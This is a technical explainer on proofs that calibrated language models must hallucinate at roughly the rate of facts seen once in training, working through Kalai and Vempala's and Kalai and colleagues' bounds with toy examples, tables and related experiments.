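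This order helps because the algorithm has access only to the text. Once we fix the text and any random choices made in training, the generator and its bins are fixed too, and only the truth still varies.

A perfect copy of the real distribution is calibrated and never hallucinates, but a generator is very unlikely to produce one by guessing. Suppose a generator picks 37 unseen factoids at random and gives each of them, and each of the 63 observed facts, a probability of 0.01. It is a perfect copy only if all 37 picks are right, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^178. The chance that even one pick is right is at most 37 × 37/999,937, or about 0.14%. If none is right, the generator hallucinates 37% of the time and is miscalibrated by 0.37, because real documents never contain its picks.

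### From the missing mass to the generator's unseen output

The training text contains only facts, so every hallucination is an unseen factoid. Whatever the generator outputs from U is therefore either a hallucination or a lucky guess:

g(H) = g(U) − g(F∩U),

where F∩U is the set of unseen facts. To show that g(H) is large, we need to show that g(U) is large and that lucky guesses are rare.

Let q be the distribution we get by averaging the true probabilities within the generator's bins. Miscalibration is the largest disagreement between q and g about the probability of any set of factoids, including U, so

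g(U) ≥ q(U) − Mis.

The proof uses calibration only in this step. For the repeater, q(U) and Mis are both 0.37, so the inequality allows g(U) to be zero, and its actual value is zero.

The missing mass is p(U), though, and the inequality has q(U). The two can differ because averaging moves probability around within a bin, and a bin may contain both observed and unseen factoids. Adding and subtracting p(U) gives

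g(H) ≥ p(U) − Mis − [p(U) − q(U)] − g(F∩U).

The hallucination rate can therefore fall below p(U) − Mis only if averaging takes probability away from U or the generator guesses well. The rest of the proof bounds both effects.

### How much averaging can take from the unseen factoids

Suppose a bin contains one unseen fact with a probability of 0.3 and two observed facts with a probability of 0.03 each. The average is 0.12, so averaging moves a probability of 0.18 from the unseen fact to the observed ones. A calibrated generator with this bin would mention the unseen fact less than half as often as real documents do.

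Lemma 2 in Kalai and Vempala's paper limits the total loss. Take a bin B with o observed and u unseen factoids. After averaging, the unseen ones hold a share u/(o+u) of the bin's whole probability. That is at least u/(o+u) of what they held before, so they lose at most the remaining o/(o+u):

loss in B ≤ p(B∩U) × o/(o+u) ≤ o × p(B∩U)/u.

The last expression is the number of observed factoids in the bin multiplied by the average true probability of the unseen ones. The bound is loose partly because it ignores the observed factoids' probability, some of which passes to the unseen ones. It also divides by u instead of o + u, which makes little difference if unseen factoids far outnumber observed ones.

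Now we average over the possible worlds, with the training text and the bins fixed. The expected value of p(B∩U)/u cannot exceed the largest expected probability of any unseen factoid. The counts o add up to |O| over all the bins, so

E[(p(U) − q(U))₊] ≤ |O| × max E[p(y)],

where the maximum is over unseen factoids y, and the small plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Bins with no unseen factoids have nothing to lose, so we can leave them out.

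In the toy world, each unseen factoid has an expected probability of 0.37/999,937. Multiplying this by the 63 observed facts gives an expected loss of at most 0.000023. The actual loss is zero because no unseen factoid is more probable than an observed fact, so averaging can only move probability into U. For example, averaging over the uniform generator's single bin raises the total for U from 0.37 to 0.99994.

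The limit depends on the bins being fixed before the truth is chosen. Das and Srivastava examined the case where the bins can depend on the truth. Someone who knew which unseen fact was common could put it in a bin with 99 rare observed facts, and averaging would then leave it with only about a hundredth of its probability. They proved that at least 1/(K+1) of the missing mass always remains after averaging, where K is the largest possible number of facts. With a million facts, that guarantees only about a millionth of the missing mass. A real generator's bins depend on its own probabilities, so it could group factoids this way only by luck.

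Averaging can reduce the total probability of unseen factoids only in bins that also contain observed ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues use this in their analysis of scientific discovery. They assume that a plausible new hypothesis never shares a bin with an observed fact, so averaging does not reduce the hypotheses' total probability.

### How often a guess can be right

Given the training text, the generator's probabilities are fixed numbers, so the expected share of lucky guesses in its output is

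E[g(F∩U)] = Σ g(y) × P(y is a fact), summed over the unseen factoids y.

The weights g(y) add up to at most one, so the weighted sum cannot exceed the largest probability that any single unseen factoid is a fact.

In the toy world, every unseen factoid has the same chance of being true, 37/999,937, or about one in 27,000. The balanced generator puts 0.37 of its output on unseen factoids, so lucky guesses make up about 0.000014 of its output. The gambler also puts 0.37 there, so its expected share of lucky guesses is the same. The only difference is that the gambler's actual share varies more, because it usually gets none of its picks right and very occasionally gets one or more right.

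Uzunoglu and colleagues call this the pivotal step. The regularity assumption rules out cases where, given the training text, one unseen factoid has a 50% chance of being true. In such a case, the limit on lucky guesses would rise to 0.5, and a generator that put all its unseen output on that factoid would be right half the time on average.

Das and Srivastava tested a case where guessing should fail. They sampled a training text from 10,000 invented biographies, each a line with a name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. They trained simple models that predict each word from the previous one to four words. Every generated line that was absent from the training text was also absent from the full list of 10,000, so the models never guessed an unseen biography correctly. They acknowledge that this was predictable, because the items on a line have no real connection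 to one another.

### Theorem 1

Putting the two limits together gives Kalai and Vempala's Theorem 1. For any training text and any generator,

E[(p(U) − Mis − g(H))₊] ≤ max P(y is a fact) + |O| × max E[p(y)],

with both maxima over the unseen factoids. The quantity on the left is the expected shortfall, meaning the amount by which the hallucination rate falls below the missing mass minus miscalibration. The expectation is over all the worlds that could have produced the text. The theorem holds for any way of choosing the bins that depends on the generator and not on the truth.

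Theorem 1 does not assume that falsehoods outnumber facts or that the text gives no clues. Those assumptions are needed to make the right-hand side small:

- If the facts are regular, every unseen factoid has the same chance of being a fact. That chance is the expected number of unseen facts divided by |U|, which is at most |F|/|U|.
- If the probabilities are also regular, every unseen factoid has the same expected probability, at most 1/|U|. Multiplying by |O| gives at most |O|/|U|, which is again no more than |F|/|U|, because every observed factoid is a fact.
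- Sparsity makes |F|/|U| at most e^(−s), since U contains all the false factoids.

The expected shortfall is therefore at most 2e^(−s), the bound that Kalai and Vempala use. This bound could be halved, because the observed and unseen facts together make up F. Adding their counts before dividing by |U| gives e^(−s) for the whole right-hand side.

In the toy world, the right-hand side is (37 + 23.3)/999,937, or about 0.00006. The value of e^(−s) is 100/999,900, or about 0.0001.

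The proof also shows why the bound is weaker if only the facts are regular. An unseen factoid's expected probability is still no larger than its chance of being a fact, because p(y) is zero when y is false and at most one when it is true. The upper limit on how much missing mass averaging can remove is then |O|e^(−s), and |O| can be as large as n. Regular probabilities remove the factor of n by spreading the missing mass evenly over U.

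### From an average to a guarantee

The shortfall can be small on average but still large in a few worlds. Markov's inequality limits how common those worlds can be. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches k times its average is at most 1/k. Otherwise, those cases alone would make the average larger than it is.

The plus sign in the theorem counts negative shortfalls as zero, because otherwise surplus hallucinations in some worlds could cancel serious shortfalls in others. The uniform generator has such a surplus, with a hallucination rate 0.63 higher than the missing mass requires.

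The average shortfall in the toy world is at most 0.00006, so with a probability of at least 99% the shortfall is below 100 times that, or 0.006. This gives

g(H) ≥ 0.37 − Mis − 0.006.

The next table checks the result for the three generators.

| Generator | Unseen output, g(U) | Mis | Hallucination rate, g(H) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.37 | 0 | 0.36999 | 0.364 |
| Repeater | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.006 |
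| Uniform | 0.99994 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.364 |

The bound is nearly exact for the balanced generator and the repeater, and very loose for the uniform generator. Each of these generators has the same hallucination rate in every world that fits the text, because none of them favours one unseen factoid over another. The allowance for luck matters for generators like the gambler. When none of its picks is right, its hallucination rate and miscalibration are both 0.37, so the bound gives no positive minimum. When all of its picks are right, both are zero and the bound fails, which can happen because the bound holds with less than 100% confidence.

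In the general proof, Kalai and Vempala give this step two thirds of the total failure probability δ. They therefore multiply the average of 2e^(−s) by 3/(2δ), which produces the term 3e^(−s)/δ in Corollary 1.

Markov's inequality uses nothing about the shortfall except its average, so it becomes useless at very high confidence. At 99.99%, the allowance in the toy world would be 0.6, more than the whole missing mass. Das and Srivastava found another argument that still works there. A generator can either scatter its unseen output or concentrate it:

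- If no unseen factoid gets more than 1/101 of g(U), then the unseen facts, of which there are at most 100, together get at most 100/101 of it. At least 1/101 is certain to be false.
- If some unseen factoid gets more than 1/101 of g(U), that factoid is itself false with a probability of more than 99.99%.

In both cases, g(H) is at least g(U)/101 with probability above 99.99%. For the balanced generator, this guarantees only a hallucination rate of at least 0.0037, about a hundredth of its actual rate. Still, the bound shows that no strategy for choosing what to say about unseen factoids is likely to avoid hallucination altogether.

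### Where Good–Turing enters

So far the proof has used the true missing mass. We could calculate it in the toy world because we knew that there were 100 equally likely facts and that the text contained 63 of them. A developer with real text knows neither the number of facts nor their probabilities.

Kalai and Vempala therefore bring in the one-sided concentration bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ/3,

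p(U) ≥ monofact rate − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Substituting this for p(U) gives Corollary 1. The Markov step fails with probability at most 2δ/3 and the Good–Turing step with probability at most δ/3, so the probability that either fails is at most δ.

The Markov step fixes the text and treats the world as random, while the Good–Turing step does the reverse. We can still add their failure probabilities because both failures are events defined on the same random pair of world and text.

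But replacing p(U) with the monofact rate weakens the guarantee. Das and Srivastava state the bound in terms of p(U), and it then holds with high probability for every individual training text. With the monofact rate, it holds only for most texts, because some give a poor estimate of the missing mass. In a toy text with 63 different facts in 100 documents, the missing mass is 0.37, but the monofact rate can range from 0.26 to 0.62, depending on how many facts appear exactly once. These extremes are very unlikely. The expected monofact rate is about 0.37, and the estimate is typically off by about eight percentage points.

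With only 100 documents, the allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is 0.54, so Corollary 1 gives no useful bound for the toy world unless the monofact rate is very high. The version with p(U) still applies because it has no such allowance.

Enlarging the toy world fixes the problem. Suppose there are a million documents and ten billion factoids, of which a million are equally likely facts. The monofact rate should be about 0.368. At 95% confidence, the allowances are 0.006 for Markov's inequality and 0.005 for sampling error, so a calibrated generator must hallucinate at least about 35.6% of the time.

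### What a developer can calculate

A developer can calculate the monofact rate just by counting, before training any model, but the rate alone implies nothing about what a generator will do. Calibration makes the generator produce unseen factoids at a similar rate, and almost all of them are false because of sparsity and regularity.

Miscalibration depends on the unknown true probabilities, so Miao and Kearns propose estimating it from how often the facts in a sample fall in each bin. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to compare these frequencies with the generator's totals for the bins, and replace Mis in the bound with √(D/2). They subtract a further allowance for sampling error, which grows with the number of bins. With 200 bins at 99% confidence, this allowance is about 0.027 for 100,000 documents and 0.085 for 10,000.

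This version of the bound is flawed because Miao and Kearns take the frequencies from the training text itself. All of that text and all of the repeater's output fall in the repeater's bin of observed facts, so the divergence is zero. In the enlarged toy world, their formula would then require the repeater to hallucinate about 35% of the time, although it never does. The inequality behind their sampling allowance assumes that the bins do not depend on the sample, but a trained generator's bins do. Measuring the frequencies on fresh documents would avoid this problem and reveal the miscalibration, because about 37% of those documents would state facts to which the repeater gives no probability.

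Miao and Kearns trained simple models on film lines to predict each item on a line from the one before. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to only about 50%. The proof allows a gap this large only if the models are badly miscalibrated, and they found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate.

The bound can also be turned around to give a minimum for miscalibration:

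Mis ≥ monofact rate − g(H) − the two allowances.

For 10,000 film lines with a monofact rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of 50%, miscalibration is at least about 0.44 at 99% confidence, if the film facts are close enough to regular. A developer could use this bound without knowing the true probabilities, as long as they can check a sample of the model's output for false statements. A low bound would not show that the model is calibrated, because the actual miscalibration could be higher.

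A developer who already has a trained generator can skip both calibration and Good–Turing. Das and Srivastava call g(U) the innovation rate. Estimating it takes a sample of the generator's output and a search of the training text, and no knowledge of the true probabilities. Assuming only sparsity and regular facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

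In the toy world at 99% confidence, at least 99% of any generator's unseen output is false. The uniform generator's hallucination rate is therefore at least 0.99, compared with a lower bound of 0.364 from the missing mass. The 99% bound also applies to post-trained models that have lost their calibration. The search has to recognise reworded facts, because it would otherwise count a true statement in new words as unseen. In an experiment with customer reviews, Das and Srivastava tried counting an output as new only if a language-comparison model rated its similarity to every training review below 0.95.

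## The bound for models that answer prompts and can decline

Kalai and Vempala's generator writes documents without a prompt, but people mostly use language models by asking them questions, and a model can reply "I don't know". Das and Srivastava keep to the simpler setting of an empty prompt and refer readers to Kalai and colleagues for a version with prompts. That version appeared in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, and Kalai and colleagues published a revised paper in *Nature* on 22 April 2026. The same theorem about arbitrary facts is Theorem 2 in the first paper and Theorem 3 in the second. For calibrated models, it gives a lower bound on the error rate that is close to the number of prompts answered exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples.

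### Prompts, answers and refusals

In this setting, a prompt c might ask for one person's birthday. The correct answer is drawn uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, R_c, and the other members of R_c form the set of wrong answers, E_c. For birthdays in a fixed format, R_c contains 365 dates and E_c contains 364. The draws for different prompts are independent, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help predict the next one.

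Each training example is a prompt and a response. The prompt is c with probability μ(c), and the response is the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise. Declining counts as valid, so a trained model errs only when its response to c is in E_c. Its error rate, err, is the probability of such a response to a prompt drawn from μ, and it replaces the hallucination rate g(H).

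The bound assumes that training text consists of dialogues with the prompts that users will later type. Kalai and colleagues accept that real training text does not, and they say that error rates may be even higher as a result. That is plausible if users ask about people who are more obscure than those in the training text, but users who ask mainly about celebrities should see fewer errors.

### Prompts answered once

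Suppose the training data consists of ten examples about the birthdays of six people.

| Person | Times answered | Times declined |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 |
| Eve | 2 | 0 |
| Fay | 0 | 1 |

A prompt is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, no matter how many others decline it. Ben and Cleo are therefore the singletons. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, so here it is 2/10.

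The quantity it estimates is the probability that the next example will answer a prompt that no training example has answered. We can call this the missing mass of answered prompts, M_A. If U is the set of prompts without an answer in the training data, then

M_A = Σ μ(c)α_c, summed over the prompts in U.

Dev and Fay belong to U even though they appear in the data, because "I don't know" gives no information about a birthday. Everyone who never appears in the data also belongs to U.

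### Treating all refusals as one item

Good–Turing estimation does not apply directly to the ten examples. If we treat each pair of prompt and response as an item, six of the ten examples are singletons, including all four refusals, so the estimate is 60%. This estimate includes the chance of a refusal for a new person, which M_A leaves out.

Kalai and colleagues solve this by replacing every refusal, whatever the prompt, with the same item. The sample then contains "I don't know" four times, Ada's and Eve's birthdays twice each, and Ben's and Cleo's once each. Two of the ten items are singletons, which matches sr.

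The draws in the modified sample are still independent and come from one distribution, so the ordinary guarantee for GT and M holds. It remains to check how far the modified sample's GT and M can be from sr and M_A:

- GT is equal to sr unless the data contains exactly one refusal. That refusal is then a singleton itself, and GT is 1/n too high.
- M is equal to M_A if the data contains any refusal. If it contains none, M also includes the source's overall probability of declining.

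The second gap can be large only if the source often declines but none of the n examples is a refusal. If the source declines with probability at least ln(5/δ)/n, the chance of seeing no refusal is at most δ/5. So with probability at least 1 − δ/5, the gap between M and M_A is at most ln(5/δ)/n. For a million examples and δ = 0.01, this bound is about six in a million.

Giving the remaining four fifths of δ to the two-sided bound on |M − GT| and rounding up produces

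|M_A − sr| ≤ 4.42√(ln(5/δ)/n).

Refusals therefore barely reduce accuracy. The constant rises from 2.42 to 4.42 only because the proof shortens the formula by replacing two terms of order 1/n with a larger one of order 1/√n.

### From answering to classifying

Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mixture of responses from the source and random wrong answers. They prove that err is at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus 2/min|E_c| and a miscalibration term, δ_cal.

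The bound subtracts 2/min|E_c| to account for valid responses that the classifier rejects but the model sometimes gives. Each prompt has at most two such responses, the correct answer and "I don't know", and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/min|E_c|. For birthdays, the deduction is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points.

To define δ_cal, let T be the set of prompt–response pairs that the classifier labels valid. Then

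δ_cal = |g(T) − p(T)|,

the difference between the share of the model's responses that fall in T and the share of the source's that do. This is a much weaker requirement than Kalai and Vempala's, because it compares the two distributions on only one set. Without prompts, δ_cal can never exceed Mis if Mis uses exact groups, since T is then a union of those groups.

Pretraining should make δ_cal small for the same reason that it should correct simple overconfidence. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln g(r|c) over responses r to prompts c. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for responses in T by a factor s, then renormalize so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is g(T) − p(T). If the model can represent this change and its loss is at a minimum, the derivative is zero, so δ_cal = 0.

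But this argument is about the average loss over the source, whereas training only measures the loss on a sample, so a model that has memorised its examples can still be miscalibrated on new ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest estimating δ_cal by comparing the model's output with training samples, which has the same flaw as Miao and Kearns's estimate of miscalibration.

### Drawing the unseen answers after training

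The classifier can be perfect on prompts whose answers appear in the training data, because the model can memorise those answers. On other prompts, it can do no better on average than a coin toss.

Suppose no training example gives Dev's birthday. The trained model then cannot depend on the date, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. This does not change any of the probabilities, just as fixing the training text first did not change them in the proof without prompts.

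By then the classifier is fixed, and it labels some number k of the 365 dates valid. The true date is equally likely to be any of them, so

- the classifier wrongly rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365,
- and it wrongly accepts, on average, a share k/365 of the wrong dates.

These add up to one whatever k is. The test gives the true date the same weight as all the wrong dates together, so the average error rate is one half. A classifier has this error rate whether it accepts every date, rejects every date or accepts only one.

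Each prompt in U therefore adds at least μ(c)α_c/2 to the classifier's average error rate. These contributions sum to at least M_A/2 over U, and the factor of two in the reduction doubles this to M_A. A calibrated model must therefore err at about the rate at which the source answers prompts that have no answer in the training data.

### Why the unanswered prompts must be rare

So far this holds only on average over the possible answers, whereas the theorem states that it holds with 99% probability. Kalai and Vempala used Markov's inequality for that step, which weakened their bound considerably. Here the answers to different prompts are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, but it is useful only if no single prompt in U has a large probability.

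Suppose M_A is 20%, all of it from one person, and the classifier accepts 182 of the 365 dates. Twice the classifier's error rate on that person is about 0.1 if the true date is among the 182, and about 0.3 otherwise. The average is 0.2, but which value occurs depends on a single random pick. If 2,000 people share the 20% equally, the high and low values nearly balance out, and the total is typically within about 0.002 of 0.2.

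Hoeffding's inequality measures this risk by the sum of the squares of μ(c)α_c over the prompts in U. Since these probabilities add up to at most one, the sum of their squares is at most the largest of them. Kalai and colleagues therefore need an upper limit on the largest, and they use

ζ = ln(3n/δ)/n.

At most 1/ζ prompts can have an answer probability of ζ or more. Each of these stays unanswered in n examples with probability at most e^(−ζn), which is δ/(3n). Multiplying the two bounds shows that U contains at least one such prompt with probability at most δ/3. McAllester and Schapire used the same argument when they trimmed the missing mass. For a million examples and δ = 0.01, ζ is about 20 in a million, so if the prompt for someone's birthday has a higher answer probability than that, the birthday almost certainly appears in the examples.

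Given this limit, Hoeffding's inequality implies that twice the classifier's error rate is at least M_A − √(2ζ ln(6/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ/6.

### The lower bound

Replacing M_A with sr and adding up the allowances gives the theorem. With probability at least 99% over the answers and the training examples, any training algorithm produces a model with

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ_cal.

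For a general failure probability δ, the third term is 6 ln(3n/δ)/√n. The logarithm of n comes from ζ, and the constant 6 is large because Kalai and colleagues combine the Good–Turing and Hoeffding allowances into one simpler term.

For birthdays, the allowance for lucky guesses is much smaller than in Kalai and Vempala's corollary. With 364 false dates for each true one, it was 82 percentage points at 99% confidence and is now 0.55 points. It also no longer grows as δ shrinks. However, the allowance for sampling is larger, at 11.8 points instead of 0.6 for a million examples.

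The new deduction still makes the bound uninformative for questions with few possible answers. For true-or-false questions, min|E_c| is 1, so the deduction is 2 and the bound is always negative. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for questions with one valid response and no option to decline. It has no calibration term and does not involve singletons, because it concerns models too limited to represent the right answer.

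Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each, and likewise "his mind". If these are the only two completions and both prompts are equally common, the model is wrong half the time, however often the training data contains either sentence.

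### An algorithm that reaches it

The theorem has a second half, which shows that calibration alone does not force the error rate much above sr. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises or guesses:

1. If the training data answers a prompt, the model gives that answer with probability α_c and declines otherwise.
2. If the data does not answer it, the model still declines with probability 1 − α_c, but divides the remaining α_c equally among all the possible answers.

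The model errs only in the second case. A guess among 365 dates is wrong with probability 364/365, so for birthdays the error rate is exactly M_A × 364/365. Replacing M_A with sr gives, with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√n.

The model is perfectly calibrated at every threshold, not just the one that defines T. For an unanswered prompt, all the dates have the same probability, so any threshold puts either all of them in T or none. In both cases the model and the source give the dates in T the same total probability.

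The algorithm needs as input each α_c, the probability that the source answers prompt c. The theorem treats these probabilities as fixed in advance, but a real training algorithm would have to learn them. The upper bound also applies only to this algorithm. Other calibrated models can do much worse, as the uniform generator did.

### What declining changes

Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the lower bound. The memorise-or-guess model declines as often as the source does, but it cannot decline only when it lacks the answer. Suppose the source declines half of all prompts and sr is 20%. The model then answers the other half and is wrong on about 20% of all prompts, so about 40% of its answers are false.

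A model that memorised the same answers and declined every other prompt would never err, but like the repeater, it would be miscalibrated by the missing mass. All its responses fall in T, while the source's answers to the prompts it declines fall outside it. So δ_cal = M_A, and the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

An experiment in the *Nature* paper shows how many errors a model can avoid by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first unchanged and then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit.

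| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Credit only for correct answers | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the note, the model answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. These figures are not a test of the theorem, because GPT-5-mini is a post-trained model, but they are consistent with the theorem's account, in which declining avoids guesses that would mostly be wrong.

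### Birthdays in numbers

The table gives the bounds at 99% confidence for three numbers of birthday examples, assuming that the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and δ_cal is zero. The fourth column uses the proof's separate allowances for Good–Turing and Hoeffding, which Kalai and colleagues later merge.

| n | Sampling allowance | Lower bound | Lower bound before merging | Upper bound for memorise-or-guess |
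|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.903 | −0.71 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| 10^6 | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 10^9 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With 10,000 examples, the theorem guarantees nothing. The lower bound becomes positive at about 330,000 examples, reaches about 8% at a million and is close to the singleton rate at a billion. At a million examples, more than half of the gap between the lower bound and sr comes from merging the allowances to simplify the formula, so the 8% figure reflects that simplification more than the lowest error rate a calibrated model could achieve.

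These figures require 20% of the training *examples* to be singletons, not 20% of the people. Summaries of the result usually leave this distinction unclear. For example, the United Nations University article *Why AI keeps making up facts* refers only to 20% of birthday facts.

If 20% of the people with a stated birthday have it stated only once, sr is at most about 11%. The other 80% have at least two examples each, so there are at least 1.8 examples per person on average, and 0.2/1.8 is about 11%. Examples that decline to answer would lower sr further. For sr to reach 20%, at least a third of the people must be singletons.

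Measuring the singleton rate as a share of examples rather than people can make the bound too small to matter. Suppose a billion examples state the birthdays of 100 million people, and 20 million of these people appear only once. The singleton rate is 2% of examples, and the lower bound is 0.9%. As a share of people, the rate would be 20% and the bound 19%.

The technology news site Dataconomy also wrongly reported that the study had found about 20% of notable people's birthdays appeared only once in the training set. Kalai and colleagues did not count birthdays in any training set. They chose 20% as a hypothetical figure to illustrate the theorem.

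## Whether the bound can be improved, and which assumptions it needs

The memorise-or-guess algorithm shows that a calibrated model answering prompts need not err much more often than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar result for generators without prompts. The algorithm rules out a much higher lower bound, but it does not establish which of the bound's assumptions are essential.

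### A calibrated generator at the monofact rate

Their algorithm turns a training text into a generator in three steps:

1. Divide the number of singletons by n to get the monofact rate.
2. Spread that share of the output evenly over the unseen factoids.
3. Spread the rest evenly over the observed factoids.

Every hallucination is an unseen factoid, so this generator's hallucination rate cannot exceed the monofact rate. The generator uses only two probabilities, one for unseen factoids and one for observed ones, so its miscalibration is at most the gap between the monofact rate and the missing mass, which is the error of the Good–Turing estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gap is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n), or 0.73 percentage points for a million documents at 99% confidence.

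The lower bound on hallucination for calibrated generators cannot be raised to 1.5 times the monofact rate. At a monofact rate of 20%, the higher bound would require a hallucination rate of at least 30%, but this generator is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time. The construction works in every world, so adding assumptions about the world would not make the higher bound hold.

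The deduction for miscalibration cannot be smaller either. If the bound subtracted only nine tenths of the miscalibration, it would wrongly imply that the repeater hallucinates, because the repeater's miscalibration is no larger than the missing mass.

Kalai and Vempala say their generator is neither efficient nor a good language model. It ignores how often the text repeats each fact and always words a fact the same way.

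Real models can hallucinate far more than the monofact rate, for reasons unrelated to missing facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-J 6B, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen before. They trained it with and without differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. They then gave each version the titles of articles about AI and checked the claims it wrote. On average, 37.7% of the claims were correct without differential privacy and 31.6% under the strictest setting they tried. The training articles were the same, so the number of singletons cannot explain the drop. They found that the noise flattened the model's probabilities, which may have moved some probability from correct words to incorrect ones.

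Limited memory is another possible cause of hallucination. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a model trained on every fact, so the missing mass is zero. Such a model could in principle avoid hallucination by distinguishing the facts it has seen from everything else, but it may not have the capacity to store them all accurately.

### Without regular probabilities

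The lower bound assumes both regular facts and regular probabilities. The first can hold without the second. For example, every unseen lunch report might be equally likely to be true, but a true report about a film star would appear in far more documents than one about a stranger.

For this case Kalai and Vempala have Corollary 2, in which the allowance for lucky guesses and averaging is

3rne^(−s)/δ,

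with r = 1 if the facts are fully regular. The allowance grows with the size of the training text. If there are 99,999 false lunches for each true one, it passes 100% after 333 documents at 99% confidence, and the bound becomes useless. With a million documents, keeping the allowance below one percentage point would take 30 billion falsehoods per fact, compared with 30,000 in Corollary 1.

The factor n enters when Corollary 2 replaces the number of observed factoids with n in the limit on how much missing mass averaging can remove. This limit also allows for an unseen fact that makes up nearly all of the source, even though such a fact would almost certainly have appeared in the text.

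We can remove most of the growth with the trimming argument that McAllester and Schapire used for the missing mass. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, no unseen fact has a probability above ln(2n/δ)/n. An unseen factoid is true with probability at most e^(−s), so its expected probability, counting only values below this cut-off, is at most e^(−s) ln(2n/δ)/n. Multiplying by the number of observed factoids, which is at most n, cancels the n in the denominator. Adding the limit on lucky guesses and applying Markov's inequality with the other half of δ gives an allowance of

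(2/δ) × e^(−s) × (1 + ln(2n/δ)).

For a million lunch reports at 99% confidence, this is 4.0 percentage points, before any allowance for sampling error. Corollary 2 would subtract 3,000 from a rate that is at most 1, so its lower bound would be negative and uninformative. Assuming regular probabilities therefore tightens the bound, but the main result does not need that assumption.

### When the text gives clues

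The assumption of regular facts is harder to drop. If some unseen factoids are likelier than others by a factor of up to r, Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 3 multiplies the allowance by r, provided the same limit applies to their expected probabilities. In the lunch example, the allowance rises from 0.3 percentage points to 100 when r reaches 333, even though the likeliest unseen lunch then has only about a one in 300 chance of being true.

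A single predictable diner can push r that high, and so can overlapping facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that a report of Alexa's lunch at a restaurant called Salumeria implies that she has eaten there at some point. The text may not include the second statement, but anyone who has read the report knows it is true.

But a few predictable facts do not let a calibrated generator avoid hallucination. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, and one unseen report is certain to be true but makes up only a millionth of real documents. A generator that produced that report 20% of the time would not hallucinate when it did so, but its miscalibration would be about 0.2. To stay calibrated without hallucinating, it would need predictable facts that make up nearly all the missing mass. Corollary 3 does not account for this because its proof limits lucky guesses without using calibration.

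In science, predictable facts may account for much more of the missing mass. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected rate at which a model states true facts from their frontier of plausible but unsettled statements. If each of these statements has at most a 50% chance of being true, the limit is half the sum of the monofact rate, the miscalibration and a sampling allowance. For a calibrated model and a monofact rate of 20%, new truths make up at most about 10% of the output on average. The minimum average hallucination rate then falls from about 20% to about 10%.

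They tested a related prediction by training an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. Some training sets contained no monofacts and others contained only monofacts. On unseen materials from the same database, both correct and incorrect new formulas became more common as the monofact rate rose. This is weaker evidence about individual facts, because the experiment defined a monofact as a combination of chemical elements that appeared once, and several materials can share the same combination.

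*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) also points to the importance of structure. It proves that no algorithm can reliably learn to avoid hallucination from training data alone, even if the data contains no errors and there are only two hypotheses to choose from. Learning to avoid it becomes possible if the set of facts is known to belong to a sufficiently simple family of sets, one with a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension means there is a limit to the number of items that the family can divide into facts and falsehoods in every possible way. Birthdays have no such limit if any combination of dates is possible and the number of people is unlimited.

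### Good prediction instead of calibration

Developers train models for low pretraining loss, or log-loss, rather than for calibration itself. Without prompts, log-loss is the average of −ln g(x) over real documents x. A low log-loss alone does not imply a minimum hallucination rate.

In Kalai and Vempala's counterexample, any language model is changed so that it outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves as before the other 1%. Its hallucination rate is then below 1%. The probability of each real document falls by a factor of at most 100, so the log-loss rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens and a log-loss of 2 per token, the increase is about 0.2%.

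The counterexample also works without a useless output such as "yay". In the toy world with 100 facts, we could mix the repeater and the balanced generator with weights of 99% and 1%. The mixture mostly repeats true statements but keeps a small probability for everything else. It hallucinates only 0.37% of the time, and its log-loss is about 1.4 higher than that of the balanced generator.

Neither model contradicts the lower bound, because both are badly miscalibrated. If every real document states a fact, the "yay" model's miscalibration is about 0.99. Training that fully minimised the log-loss would correct this miscalibration, by the rescaling argument that Kalai and colleagues use.

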